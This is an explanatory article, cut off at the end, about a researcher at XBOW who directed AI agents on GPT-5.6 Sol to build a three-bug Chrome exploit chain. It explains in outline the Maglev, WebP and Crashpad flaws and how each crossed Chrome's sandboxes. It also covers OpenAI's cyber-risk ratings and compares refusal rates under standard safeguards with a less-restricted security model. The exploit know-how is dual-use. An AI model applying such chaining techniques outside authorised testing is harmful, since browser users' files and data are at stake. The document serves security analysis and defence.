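# XBOW's Chrome exploit chain built with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol

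## What XBOW did and why a browser takes several bugs to break

In the first week of August 2026, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security company XBOW, built a web page that could start a program on a Windows computer as soon as someone opened the page in Google's Chrome browser. He worked with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as code search and test runs. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made generally available. The attack combined three flaws in Chrome and took six days to build. Dolan-Gavitt published the technical account, *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026), on 13 October, with a recording of the page opening Calculator in Chrome Beta, the test version that Google distributes before the ordinary release. By then Google had confirmed the flaws, fixed them and paid XBOW $250,000, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers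 Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). XBOW says that nobody used the flaws against Chrome users.

Security researchers often open Calculator to prove that they can run code on a machine, as Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile* explained. An attacker with the same access could install spyware or steal files and passwords.

### The company

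XBOW sells automated penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. Its chief executive, Oege de Moor, founded the company in January 2024. He had led GitHub Next, the research division of the code-hosting company GitHub, and XBOW credits him with creating the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In March, XBOW (2026) announced a $120 million funding round that valued the company at more than $1 billion.

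The same announcement contained the sales argument that attackers now use AI to probe everything all the time and human testers cannot keep pace. In XBOW's press release, which Taiwan's Central News Agency carried in Chinese as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), de Moor drew the same lesson from the Chrome exploit. He argued that attackers already move at this speed, so defenders must match it. The press release names XBOW's platform as the winner of the reward, while Google's release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt for two of the three bugs.

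So the company had a product to sell and a reputation to improve. In 2025 its tool reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform where companies offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* puts the number of flaws the tool had reported at 285. (Dolan-Gavitt is also an associate professor at New York University.) Outside experts were only partly impressed. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins put the tool's score at around 17 on a scale from 1 to 50, which reflected many bugs of low or medium severity. The security practitioner Amélie Koran called most of the finds "surface material". De Moor disagreed and promised harder examples, but conceded that the tool then cost more to run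 than it earned in bounties.

A Chrome exploit that reaches the computer is far from a superficial finding, which is one reason to read XBOW's account with some care. Google's fixes and payment are good evidence that the exploit worked, but the timetable and the account of how people and agents divided the work come from XBOW.

### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break a security rule. An exploit is a program or web page that uses one. Most vulnerabilities never get an exploit, and a single exploit may not achieve much. Kumari points out in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that other protections can limit what an attacker gains from one flaw. Attackers therefore combine exploits so that each sets up the next. For a browser, a full chain is a set of exploits that lets an attacker use a web page to run code on the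 computer, outside all of the browser's barriers.

A vulnerability is a zero-day while the software's maker has no fix for it. Once a fix exists, the vulnerability becomes an n-day and remains on every machine whose owner has not updated. Zero-days get more press coverage, but known, unpatched flaws enable most breaches, as Satnam Narang, a research engineer at the security company Tenable, noted in Business News This Week's *Comment from Tenable* in 2021. Each publicly recorded vulnerability normally receives a CVE, an identifier with the year and a number, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw.

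One Chrome bug from the same summer went through all of these stages. Jihyeon Jeong of Seoul National University reported CVE-2026-87491, a flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine, on 6 August 2026, the fifth of XBOW's six days. Google paid a bounty of $2,500. Attackers had a working exploit before Google shipped the fix on 8 September, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). The bug is now an n-day on any computer that still lacks the update.

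Bug bounties vary a great deal, and AI is widening the gap between them. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that payouts to researchers rose 26% year over year in the first half of 2026. She expects bounties for routine medium-severity bugs to fall as automated tools find more of them. Bounties for findings that take deeper investigation may stay the same or rise.

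### The outer barrier: the process sandbox

Nearly every web page contains programs written by strangers, and a browser runs them automatically. Chrome's designers assumed from the start that some of those programs would exploit a flaw to take control of the renderer, the part of the browser that handles them. They therefore put the renderer in its own process and had the operating system remove almost all of that process's rights, an arrangement called the process sandbox.

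On Windows, every process carries a token, a record of its rights, which Windows checks whenever the process tries to open something. The Chromium Blog (2008), from the open-source project behind Chrome, described how the renderer's token makes Windows perform two access checks, one of them against a list whose only member never has permission for anything. Both checks must succeed, so every request fails, and the post called a captured renderer "useless to an attacker".

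That proved optimistic, but the design has lasted. *Sandbox*, Chromium's current design document, tells programmers to treat everything inside the sandbox as malicious code almost from the moment it starts. Chromium combines the restricted token with three other Windows mechanisms. A "job object" stops the renderer from using the clipboard or creating further processes. A separate, invisible desktop prevents it from sending messages to other programs' windows. An integrity level, the lowest that Windows offers, bars it from writing to almost anything that more trusted programs own. When the renderer legitimately needs a file, the browser process, which has ordinary rights, checks the request against a fixed policy and either carries it out or refuses.

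Opening Calculator is a fair test of a sandbox escape because the sandbox stops a renderer from starting another program, even when an attacker fully controls the renderer. If a web page opens Calculator, the attacker's code has reached a process outside the sandbox.

The Chromium developers acknowledge that the sandbox has gaps. Code in the sandbox can still call Windows, so a Windows bug may let it out, and antivirus products that insert their own code into other programs can open new holes. Chrome's privileged processes also contain bugs, including the third bug in XBOW's chain.

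Getting through Chrome's barriers has usually taken more than one bug. At Pwnium, a hacking competition that Google sponsored in 2012, a contestant called Pinkie Pie needed six different bugs to break out of Chrome completely, according to the Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012). The number depends on what each bug lets the attacker do and on how many barriers stand in the way, and Google has added a barrier since then.

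### The inner barrier: the V8 sandbox

The addition concerns V8, the engine that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. According to *The V8 Sandbox*, a 2024 post by V8's developers, every Chrome exploit that researchers caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with a memory error in a renderer, and 60% of those errors were in V8.

Such errors are unusually hard to prevent. To run fast, V8 translates JavaScript into machine code while the page is open, and it leaves out safety checks that it treats as unnecessary. In a hypothetical example from the developers, a routine works through a list without rechecking its length. One step in the middle can run code supplied by the page, and that code shortens the list. The routine then writes past the end of the list, into memory that belongs to something else. The error comes from a wrong assumption about what a step can do. Rewriting V8 in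 a memory-safe programming language, the usual remedy for memory errors, would not remove it, because the damage happens in the machine code that V8 produces, which the language's protections do not cover.

Google's engineers therefore stopped relying on V8 being correct and set out to contain the damage from its bugs. In the keynote talk *The V8 Sandbox*, Groß (2026), one of the Google engineers on the project, described the change as one from "compiler correctness to runtime containment".

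Programs normally find things in memory through pointers, which are full addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite a pointer can aim it anywhere in the process. To limit this, V8 now keeps JavaScript objects in a reserved one-terabyte region and replaces the pointers stored there with 40-bit distances from the start of the region. Forty bits can express 2^40 distances, and 2^40 bytes is one terabyte, so whatever number an attacker writes there, the result still falls inside the region. For objects that have to live elsewhere, V8 stores a position in a table that sits outside the region, where the attacker cannot alter it. These changes slow typical workloads by about 1% or less.

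V8's developers make a pessimistic assumption about the attacker, much as the designers of the process sandbox did. According to the V8 sandbox's readme file, they assume an attacker can change anything inside the region at any moment and can probably read memory outside it. They try to prevent harmful writes outside the region.

This moves the danger to the other parts of Chrome, which constantly read values from V8's region. For years their programmers could reasonably trust those values, but now they must check them. If a value in that region says an object has five properties, the code that reads it has to allow for an attacker having written it. XBOW's second bug was in code that wrongly trusted data of this kind. V8's developers consider such mistakes easier to find and prevent than compiler bugs, and in 2024 they hoped the sandbox would eventually become easier to defend than V8 itself.

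### Why one break is not enough

A bug in V8 can give an attacker control over the memory in V8's region, but nothing in that region can direct a write to the rest of the renderer. A second bug, one that gets past the V8 sandbox, can lead to control of the whole renderer. Windows still blocks the renderer's requests, so the attacker needs a third bug to get out of the process sandbox. In *Sandboxing V8*, slides from December 2022, Samuel Groß wrote that the first goal of the V8 sandbox project was to make a Chrome attack that starts in V8 require three vulnerabilities instead of two. The V8 sandbox was still close to a proof of concept at the time, and XBOW's chain, less than four years later, had three bugs.

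The barriers also limit what an attacker can do with any single bug. In 2021, when researchers published exploits for two Chrome flaws within a week, Narang judged both flaws to be "of limited value by themselves" because neither exploit included a way to escape the process sandbox.

In November 2026, for example, attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-125350, a flaw in libxslt. Chrome used this library, which dates from 1999, to turn certain XML documents into readable web pages. The flaw was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back. Google credited two reports in its log, one on 12 October from Arni Hardarson, co-founder of the Melbourne firm Neonix Security, and an anonymous one on 6 November, according to Infobae's *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (2026). Google released the fix on 9 November and stated that an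 exploit existed "in the wild". The flaw was the eighth exploited Chrome zero-day of the year, by the count in IBTimes Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026).

The V8 sandbox did not stop the attackers because it only confines damage to V8's own memory, and libxslt is a part of the renderer outside V8. The process sandbox still confined them. Hardarson told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that loading a specially made page was enough to trigger the bug, with no permission prompt to approve. The attacker's code would then run inside the process sandbox, and the attacker would generally need another vulnerability to install malware on the computer.

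Hardarson still reasonably called the risk serious. A renderer has to hold the page it displays, so an attacker who controls it can potentially read or change that page's data, such as someone's email. It is unknown whether the real attackers had a second bug. Gerke (2026) pointed out in *Google Chrome mit aktiv ausgenutzter Sicherheitslücke* that Google has not disclosed this. The attackers may not have needed one if they only wanted what was open in the tab.

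## How one researcher and the AI agents divided the work

At a staff meeting in Malta in January 2026, XBOW set itself the challenge of breaking Chrome, and its first full chain took two months, according to The Hacker News. The six days of work on the chain that earned the reward came later, from Sunday 2 August to Friday 7 August, the week of Black Hat and DEF CON, two large security conferences in Las Vegas.

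Dolan-Gavitt calls the two-month chain "our first submission", which implies that XBOW sent it to Google. That chain evidently did not earn the $250,000 reward under the rules Google introduced in April, since the August chain was the first to earn it. It is unclear when the two months began or how many people worked on the first chain.

By August, XBOW's researchers had already been through the whole problem once, including each of Chrome's barriers. They presumably had some idea of which parts of the browser were worth searching, and may also have had notes and tools to reuse.

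### Five lines of work

The simplest way to use AI for such a job would be to ask one agent for a finished exploit. Dolan-Gavitt instead ran several campaigns in parallel, each with a narrower goal:

- a broad search for vulnerabilities in Chrome
- memory corruption in V8
- an escape from the V8 sandbox
- an escape from the process sandbox
- integration, which means joining the separate stages into one working attack

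An attack that starts in V8 has to get through the barriers in a fixed order, but its developers can build the stages in any order if they first agree on what each stage will pass to the next. Dolan-Gavitt writes that every stage had a clean interface of this kind, so XBOW could replace one component with another that used the same interface, without rebuilding the rest.

A team of human specialists can divide an attack in the same way, but each specialist can only work on one thing at a time, and a small team soon runs out of people. With agents, one person can keep several lines of work going at once and check on each when something needs their judgment.

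The agents did the hands-on work within these campaigns. They searched Chrome's public source code and tested hypotheses about where it might have flaws. When a hypothesis held up, they built a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates a flaw but may not be useful to an attacker. They also worked on the exploit stages, which are harder because each has to turn a flaw into something the next stage can use.

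The accounts differ slightly on how far the agents took those stages. Dolan-Gavitt writes that they "developed" them. The Hacker News says they wrote the first drafts of the exploit, and Playtech also refers to first versions. Turning a first draft into an attack that runs from beginning to end could take a little work or a great deal, and it is unclear whether Dolan-Gavitt did that work, directed the agents to do it, or some of both. Putting a percentage on the AI's share of the work would require knowing this.

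### What the people contributed

XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which components to join. These tasks probably took far fewer hours than the agents spent reading code, but hours are a poor measure of the researchers' contribution. Chrome is too big to search evenly, and a few minutes of guidance from someone who knows from experience where browsers tend to break can keep an agent from spending two days of a six-day project on an unpromising component.

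Challenging results matters because language models can report flaws that do not exist. Dolan-Gavitt had warned about this before, in connection with the tool XBOW used on HackerOne. NYU Tandon quotes the advice "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". XBOW addressed the problem at the time with deterministic validation, in which an ordinary program with fixed rules, rather than another language model, checks whether a reported flaw is real.

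A simple program can test a finished Chrome exploit, which either opens Calculator or doesn't. Claims made earlier in the work are often harder to check. An agent might say that a bug is worth pursuing or that a route is a dead end, and no simple program can confirm either. A person who knows which of these claims to doubt can save the project a lot of time.

Dolan-Gavitt said the team used a good deal of human expertise and judgment, according to Playtech's summary of a report by The Register, a technology news site. This statement deserves some weight because the opposite claim would do more for XBOW's sales. Playtech concludes that a model could not reproduce the attack automatically, without a specialist.

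Sources differ on whether one person or several worked with the agents. The Hacker News reports that Dolan-Gavitt built the awarded chain with them, and the press release carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) also refers to a single researcher. But Dolan-Gavitt's own account uses "we" throughout and attributes the choosing and challenging to "XBOW researchers". Most likely, Dolan-Gavitt ran the project and colleagues helped with advice and decisions. How much time those colleagues spent is unknown.

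Dolan-Gavitt saved the chronology and the orchestration (how XBOW coordinated its agents) for a talk at the end of October at Unprompted, which the security newsletter tl;dr sec's *#318* describes as a conference on AI for security practitioners. XBOW does not appear to have released a recording or slides since then.

### The bug that Google already knew

XBOW needed the interchangeable stages. The Hacker News reported that one version of the awarded chain relied on a bug Google already knew about. XBOW had backups ready, so it replaced that part and kept the rest. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows* that the known bug made that version ineligible for the reward.

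The chain therefore nearly failed as an entry to Google's reward program, though it would still have worked as an attack. A bug that Google knows about but has not yet fixed works just as well on a user's computer as an unreported one. A criminal's only reason to change the first version would have been that a fix might be on its way.

XBOW could hardly have avoided the problem by checking what others had already found, because Google normally keeps reports of security bugs private until most users have the fix. The practical protection is to have spare bugs that can replace any that others find first.

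Dolan-Gavitt describes the backup routes as part of the same campaign. If so, the six days produced more than the three stages in the final chain, which makes the short timeframe more impressive. Agents also make backup routes easier to justify. When people do all the work, a specialist could spend weeks finding a second way through a barrier, and the team might never use it.

### How much faster was it?

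Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before large language models, a full Chrome chain would have taken a team of four around six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. One researcher working for six days is about 0.3 person-months, assuming 21 working days in a month.

| Work | People | Time | Person-months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome full chain before language models | 4 | 6–9 months | 24–36 | Estimate by Dolan-Gavitt |
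| XBOW's first chain | unclear | 2 months | unclear | Dolan-Gavitt |
| The awarded chain | 1, plus some help from colleagues | 6 days | about 0.3, without the colleagues | Dolan-Gavitt; The Hacker News |

On these figures, the awarded chain took 30 to 45 times less calendar time and roughly 80 to 130 times less human labour, but there are several reasons to treat both comparisons with caution.

The baseline is XBOW's own estimate, and Dolan-Gavitt does not tie it to any particular project. It has a little outside support from De Moor, who said, according to Playtech, that a former intelligence specialist had described such operations as taking about six months. This matches the lower end of the range, but the account is third-hand and gives no team size. An intelligence agency may also want more from an exploit than XBOW did, such as working on many versions of Chrome and leaving few traces.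 Opening Calculator in one version of Chrome Beta is less demanding. If the old estimates are for exploits that meet an agency's requirements, they are not directly comparable with XBOW's work.

The earlier work is a bigger problem for the claim. XBOW took up the challenge in January and finished the awarded chain in early August, more than six months later, so it needed about as much calendar time as the conventional team in its own comparison.

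That would be an unfair way to count if XBOW's people spent most of those months on other work, which seems likely for a company with customers to serve. To cancel the saving in labour, XBOW would have had to spend at least 24 person-months, the lower end of the baseline. Four people working on Chrome full time since January would have reached that total. If the only earlier work was the two-month chain, it would have taken about twelve people. Nothing published suggests an effort of that size, and the company got two chains out of its work. So the project as a whole probably did save labour, though much less than if only the six days are counted.

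The second chain also took about a tenth as long as the first. Dolan-Gavitt contrasts both with the time before language models, so the first presumably had help from AI as well. In that case AI alone cannot explain the difference. XBOW had gained experience, may have had better models by then, and may have been lucky with the bugs it found. It is impossible to say how much each contributed.

Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that another AI-assisted team spent three months working part-time on a chain with five vulnerabilities, so AI assistance does not shorten every such project to a week.

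A proper test would need a comparison, but XBOW did not have a similar researcher attempt the same task in the same week without agents. A more useful test of the danger would give the same agents and the same budget of about $40,000 in API charges to someone who had never attacked a browser. If that person succeeded, there would be many more possible attackers than there are now. Dolan-Gavitt's remark about expertise suggests that such a person would struggle, but nobody seems to have tried it with this chain.

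The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a specialist whose company had already built one Chrome chain could build another in less than a week by directing agents. The speed seems to have surprised Dolan-Gavitt, who wrote that it is "challenging even for us".

### What the press got wrong

Some of the coverage gave the AI more credit than XBOW did. Antipov's Russian-language headline says that XBOW's AI assembled the chain "independently", but the article says that Dolan-Gavitt directed the agents and that a human chose the lines of search, assessed the results and made the decisions. It ends by warning that the work does not prove a neural network managed without human involvement.

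A hurried reader of XBOW's press release could easily think that the AI agents developed the Chrome exploit autonomously. The release calls the reward the first of its kind for an autonomous offensive security platform, but "autonomous" there describes XBOW's product. According to the same release, the agents worked with a researcher for six days, and de Moor credits human intelligence and decades of security experience alongside the models. Clint Gibler, OpenAI's head of cyber research, gives the researcher the main role, saying that an XBOW researcher used OpenAI's models to find the chain.

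DoNews' *XBOW团队6天攻破Chrome全链路漏洞获25万美元赏金* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology site, makes the opposite mistake and credits four researchers with the six days of work. The number four probably comes from Dolan-Gavitt's estimate of what a chain took before language models, which DoNews seems to have merged with the new result. According to a disclaimer under the text, an AI model generated it.

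Even four people working for six days would have spent only a little over one person-month, less than a twentieth of the baseline. The mistake matters more for what the case implies about attackers, because organisations that can put four browser specialists on one project are fairly rare, and a single specialist with a budget for AI is much easier to find.

Accounts differ on which models the agents used. Dolan-Gavitt names only GPT-5.6 Sol for the six days, but Antipov writes that the agents also ran on earlier OpenAI models, and DoNews mentions GPT-5.6 Sol "and other" models. This may not be an error, since the two outlets may have been describing the whole project, including the months before August, when XBOW could well have used older models.

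## The three bugs and the barriers they crossed

The three bugs in XBOW's chain were in a JavaScript compiler, an image decoder and a crash reporter, parts of Chrome that do unrelated jobs. Dolan-Gavitt lists what went wrong in each and what the attacker gained. In simplified form:

| Component | Ordinary job | False assumption | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maglev, a compiler in V8 | Turns JavaScript into fast machine code | A stored number would not change | Control of the memory that holds JavaScript objects |
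| Animated-WebP decoder | Turns image files into pixels | The image data would not change | A write to memory outside the V8 sandbox |
| Crashpad handler | Records the state of crashed processes | A paused process would stay still | Code running outside the process sandbox |

The chain needed three bugs to cross two barriers because the Maglev bug crossed neither. It gave the attacker control of memory inside the V8 sandbox, which V8's developers already assume an attacker can gain.

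### Maglev and the number that could change

V8 starts by interpreting a page's JavaScript. While the program runs, V8 records how it behaves and passes the parts that run more often to compilers, which produce faster code. The Maglev compiler is the middle option between the interpreter and TurboFan, the compiler that produces V8's fastest code. According to V8's *Maglev*, the Maglev compiler compiles code about ten times faster than TurboFan, so V8 can use it earlier.

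Much of the speed comes from predictions. If an object has always had the same layout, Maglev can produce code that handles only that layout, plus a quick check that the layout hasn't changed. Some predictions don't need the check, because V8 will discard the machine code if the relevant fact changes. Other facts can change without V8 discarding the code, so Maglev may use them only while they are guaranteed to hold.

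When a prediction fails, V8 returns to slower, more general code, a step called deoptimization. This is difficult because the fast code saves time by skipping some of the objects the program describes, and may keep only the values they would contain. V8 then has to build the missing objects partway through running the program.

The Maglev bug was in this rebuilding step. V8 reused a number that could still change, in a place where its compilers were allowed to treat the number as a constant. If the number changes, machine code that was correct for the old value may be wrong for the new one. V8's developers had written in a comment elsewhere in the source code that numbers of this kind are immutable.

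The attacker could then read and write anywhere in the 4 GiB area where V8 keeps most JavaScript objects, a small part of the one-terabyte region that the V8 sandbox encloses.

V8's developers wrote in 2024 that roughly half of the bugs found and exploited in the engine affected one of its compilers. Removing the compilers would leave the other half. If Google also rewrote the rest of V8 in a memory-safe language, demanding calculations could take 1.5 to 10 times as long, or more. Features that make Chrome faster have helped attackers before. According to the Chromium Blog, Pinkie Pie's six-bug chain in 2012 began with prerendering, which lets a site tell Chrome what to prepare in advance.

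### The WebP decoder and the image that could change

WebP is an image format that can also hold animations. Chrome's decoder uses an image's dimensions to turn its compressed data into pixels. In this bug, the decoder applied dimensions it had worked out earlier to image data that had since changed. ilsoftware.it, an Italian technology site, compares this to using the size of one image to decode the pixels of another. The decoder then wrote some of the data outside the memory Chrome had set aside for it.

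That let the attacker make one write of their choosing outside V8's region, which was enough to take control of the renderer. The renderer was still inside the process sandbox at this point. The summary in The Hacker News omits the renderer takeover and goes straight from the single write to running code on the computer.

The V8 sandbox worked as designed, but the attacker still got out. Dolan-Gavitt says that XBOW did not attack the sandbox itself. The exploit took advantage of a mistake in Blink, the part of Chrome that displays pages, which relied on data inside the sandbox staying the same. The sandbox deliberately does not guarantee this. Under V8's readme, however, harmful writes outside the sandbox count as sandbox violations, so the WebP bug qualifies as one, although the faulty code was not part of V8.

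In 2024, V8's developers reported that nearly all the sandbox violations found by then were simple memory errors, such as a missing check on the length of a list. The WebP bug was also a simple memory error, but it was in an image decoder, which is not an obvious place to look for a hole in a JavaScript sandbox.

### Crashpad and the process that could still move

Crashpad helps developers find out why a program crashed. Users seldom report crashes, and developers often cannot reproduce those that are reported. Chrome therefore records crashes automatically and may send the records to a server if the user has consented. A crashed process may be unable to produce this record reliably, because damaged memory often caused the crash.

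Chromium's *Crashpad Overview Design* describes a separate process, the handler, that creates crash reports. The handler pauses the failing process, copies selected parts of its memory into a snapshot, adds details such as which program files the process had loaded, and writes the result to disk. Programs can also request a report without crashing, and then resume once the handler has finished.

The handler's code relied on the paused renderer not changing. If the handler failed to read part of the renderer's memory, it treated the failure as permanent, even though that memory could still change. This is reasonable after an accidental crash, because a crashed program is unlikely to rearrange its memory while the handler is reading it, but an attacker who controls the renderer can do so deliberately. The mistake led to an overflow in the handler, which let the attacker run code in a process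 outside the sandbox.

This kind of helper process is sensitive because it connects the least trusted part of the browser to a much more powerful one. According to Chromium's sandbox document, as of Chrome 75 the crash handler ran at the "medium" integrity level, like the main browser process and most desktop programs, while renderers ran at the lowest level, "untrusted". An attacker's code running in the handler is no longer subject to the rules that prevent a renderer from starting programs.

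Google could not simply give the handler a renderer's restrictions, because the handler has to read the memory of other processes and those restrictions exist partly to prevent that.

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to combine no more than two of the following: untrustworthy input, a programming language that permits memory errors, and high privilege. The crash handler seems to have combined all three. Its input came from a renderer, which Chromium's developers say to treat as malicious. This kind of overflow suggests that the handler was written in an unsafe language, and its process had roughly the rights of an ordinary desktop program. *The Rule Of 2* acknowledges that some existing code breaks the rule, such as Chrome's networking process on Windows.

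For tasks that need high privilege, the document recommends having a sandboxed process parse the complex data and pass on a simple result. That would only partly suit a crash handler, because a more privileged process would still have to fetch the memory. But code that only copies bytes gives an attacker less to exploit than code that also interprets them.

The WebP decoder, by contrast, appears to have followed the rule. It ran in a renderer, which Chromium counts as low privilege, so it could be written in an unsafe language even though it processed untrustworthy images. Under the rule, privilege depends on the process, but the V8 sandbox is a boundary within a process. Because the decoder is outside that sandbox, it can write to memory that the page's JavaScript cannot reach, even in a low-privilege process.

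### Why each bug fell short alone

With only the Maglev bug, an attacker could have tampered with JavaScript objects, most of them probably from the attacker's own page. According to The Hacker News, the WebP stage used the control that the Maglev bug provided. The Crashpad stage needed a renderer the attacker already controlled, because an ordinary web page cannot make its renderer misbehave while the handler examines it.

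Fixing any one of the three bugs would have stopped this chain, but perhaps only briefly, because XBOW had backup routes.

### The same mistake in three places

ilsoftware.it points out that the three bugs share a weakness: the code relied on a condition without making sure that it would remain true. Taken broadly, this could describe a large share of all software vulnerabilities, so the resemblance is easy to overstate. But XBOW's three bugs have something more specific in common. In each case the code depended on something staying the same, and another part of the system could change it.

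This is a familiar kind of error, with the same form as the V8 developers' example of the list that shrinks partway through a routine. It is therefore weak evidence that AI agents find a new class of bug. The agents may have found an old class faster, or XBOW's researchers may have directed them towards it.

Programmers can avoid the error by copying the data first and working only from the copy. Chromium's rule already requires this for one common message format when the message arrives in memory that an untrusted process can also change. Programmers can also check a value again immediately before using it, or have the system discard any work that depends on a value once the value changes, as V8 does for some of Maglev's predictions. Copies and repeated checks take time, and browser developers are under constant pressure to save it. Leaving out a check is safe only if another part of the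 program guarantees the result.

This is difficult to catch in code review. Each piece of code can look correct on its own, and the reviewer may have to study a different component to discover that the guarantee does not exist. In Maglev's case, the rule was in one file and the code that broke it was in another. A reviewer should ask what keeps a value from changing, and whether the answer still holds if an attacker controls the process that supplied the value. Crashpad's assumption would pass review if the reviewer considered only ordinary crashes.

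Automated tests can check part of this. V8 has a test mode that lets a test program alter anything inside the sandbox, as a successful attacker could, and then checks for memory access outside it. Developers can combine this mode with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. But a test that runs V8 by itself never reaches Chrome's image decoders. To find a bug like the one in WebP, the test has to include the surrounding browser code and change the data while that code is using it.

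AI agents might help here too, because they can compare a rule in one part of a large program with code in another. According to ilsoftware.it, their speed can help people fix vulnerabilities as well as exploit them.

### What the demonstration covered

XBOW's recording shows a copy of Chrome Beta on Windows, with a signature that identifies it as Google's own build. This matters because an exploit would prove much less against a version of V8 built with deliberate test weaknesses, or against Chromium started with the process sandbox turned off. The user only had to load the page, without clicking on anything in it or downloading a file.

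All three bugs were in Chrome. The chain did not need a flaw in Windows, though Antipov's headline about breaking into "Chrome and Windows" could suggest that XBOW found one. The attacker's code ended up in Chrome's crash handler, which would normally give it about the same rights as the user's other programs. Those rights are enough to do serious harm to the user's files. Complete control of Windows would normally require more rights, and opening Calculator does not show that the attacker had such control.

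XBOW did not show the chain working on macOS, Linux or a phone. Chrome also uses the V8 sandbox on those systems, so some of the same bugs may have existed there. The Crashpad stage is less likely to carry over, because it depended on how Windows pauses a process and Crashpad works differently on each operating system. On iOS, for example, it has no separate handler process.

According to Playtech, XBOW estimated that about a billion people using Chrome on Windows were potentially exposed before the fixes. The figure counts the software's users, and Playtech stresses that it does not mean a billion computers were compromised. The recording shows only one version of Chrome Beta, so it does not prove that the finished exploit would have worked on all their machines. An attacker might have had to adapt it to the ordinary release.

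There is also no sign of real victims. XBOW can vouch for how its own exploit was used, but it cannot know whether anyone else had found the same bugs. Google, for one, already knew about a bug used in one version of the chain.

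## What it means that the model was public

Whether other people could have built the same attack depends partly on whether they could use the same AI. The Hacker News headline's phrase "Public OpenAI Model" is accurate in that OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol to the general public by August. But OpenAI also gives approved security professionals a version of the service that blocks fewer requests, and it is unknown which version XBOW had.

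### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. Hashim (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, that the White House told OpenAI in late June 2026 not to release the models to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The government was worried about cyberattacks, which was also why it had blocked Fable, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, earlier that month. Hashim welcomed the intervention but complained that officials had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

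The general release came at about the time Altman had hoped. On 9 July, OpenAI described the models as broadly available in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on their abilities and safety tests. XBOW began its six-day run 24 days later. Approved customers had a two-week head start on everyone else, but the three bugs were still in Chrome in August.

The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covers more than one model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, ChatGPT received a new version of Sol in August, while the coding tool Codex kept the July version. It is unclear which version XBOW's agents used, though OpenAI gave both the same cyber risk rating.

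### High but below Critical

That rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling models that could contribute to severe harm. The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

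A model counts as Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, "without human intervention". It also counts if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

OpenAI rated Sol High, which is below Critical. It can release a model rated High if it adds safeguards it considers sufficient. In early August, OpenAI said it was holding back a newer model, Astra, because preliminary tests suggested it might reach Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*.

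OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns models that work alone and on many systems. XBOW attacked one browser, with a specialist in charge, so its result doesn't prove that OpenAI rated Sol too low, even though Chrome is well defended and the agents helped to produce working zero-day exploits for it.

OpenAI had run a test called VulnLMP that was fairly similar to XBOW's project. It gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, and tools for following many leads in parallel over several days. Sol found credible memory errors and turned some of them into parts of an exploit, but it never produced a full chain on its own. OpenAI wrote that the main obstacle was judgement, because Sol was not good enough at deciding which leads deserved a serious effort or at ruling out bugs that could only crash a program.

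XBOW's researchers did much of this work by choosing targets and challenging results, so their success is roughly what one would expect from adding an expert to OpenAI's test. The comparison is loose because the tools and budgets presumably differed and OpenAI's test runs also had some supervision.

Outside testers found similar limits. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks, gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting new flaws in current products. Sol solved 19 of them, but none of the nine hardest.

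The "below Critical" rating still holds, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A criminal group with one good specialist only needs a model that makes the specialist much faster, not one that works alone. OpenAI wrote in the system card that Sol's improvements do not necessarily remove the bottlenecks that hold back existing attackers, especially against well-defended targets. Building a Chrome chain in six days is evidence against that view, at least for the exploit itself. A real operation would also have to get victims to the page and avoid detection.

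### What the 1.5% figure counts

On 10 August, three days after XBOW finished, OpenAI published figures that seem hard to reconcile with the Chrome exploit. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built on Sol, trained further for security work and made less likely to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the higher-risk security requests in an internal OpenAI benchmark, while Sol with its standard safeguards completed 1.5%.

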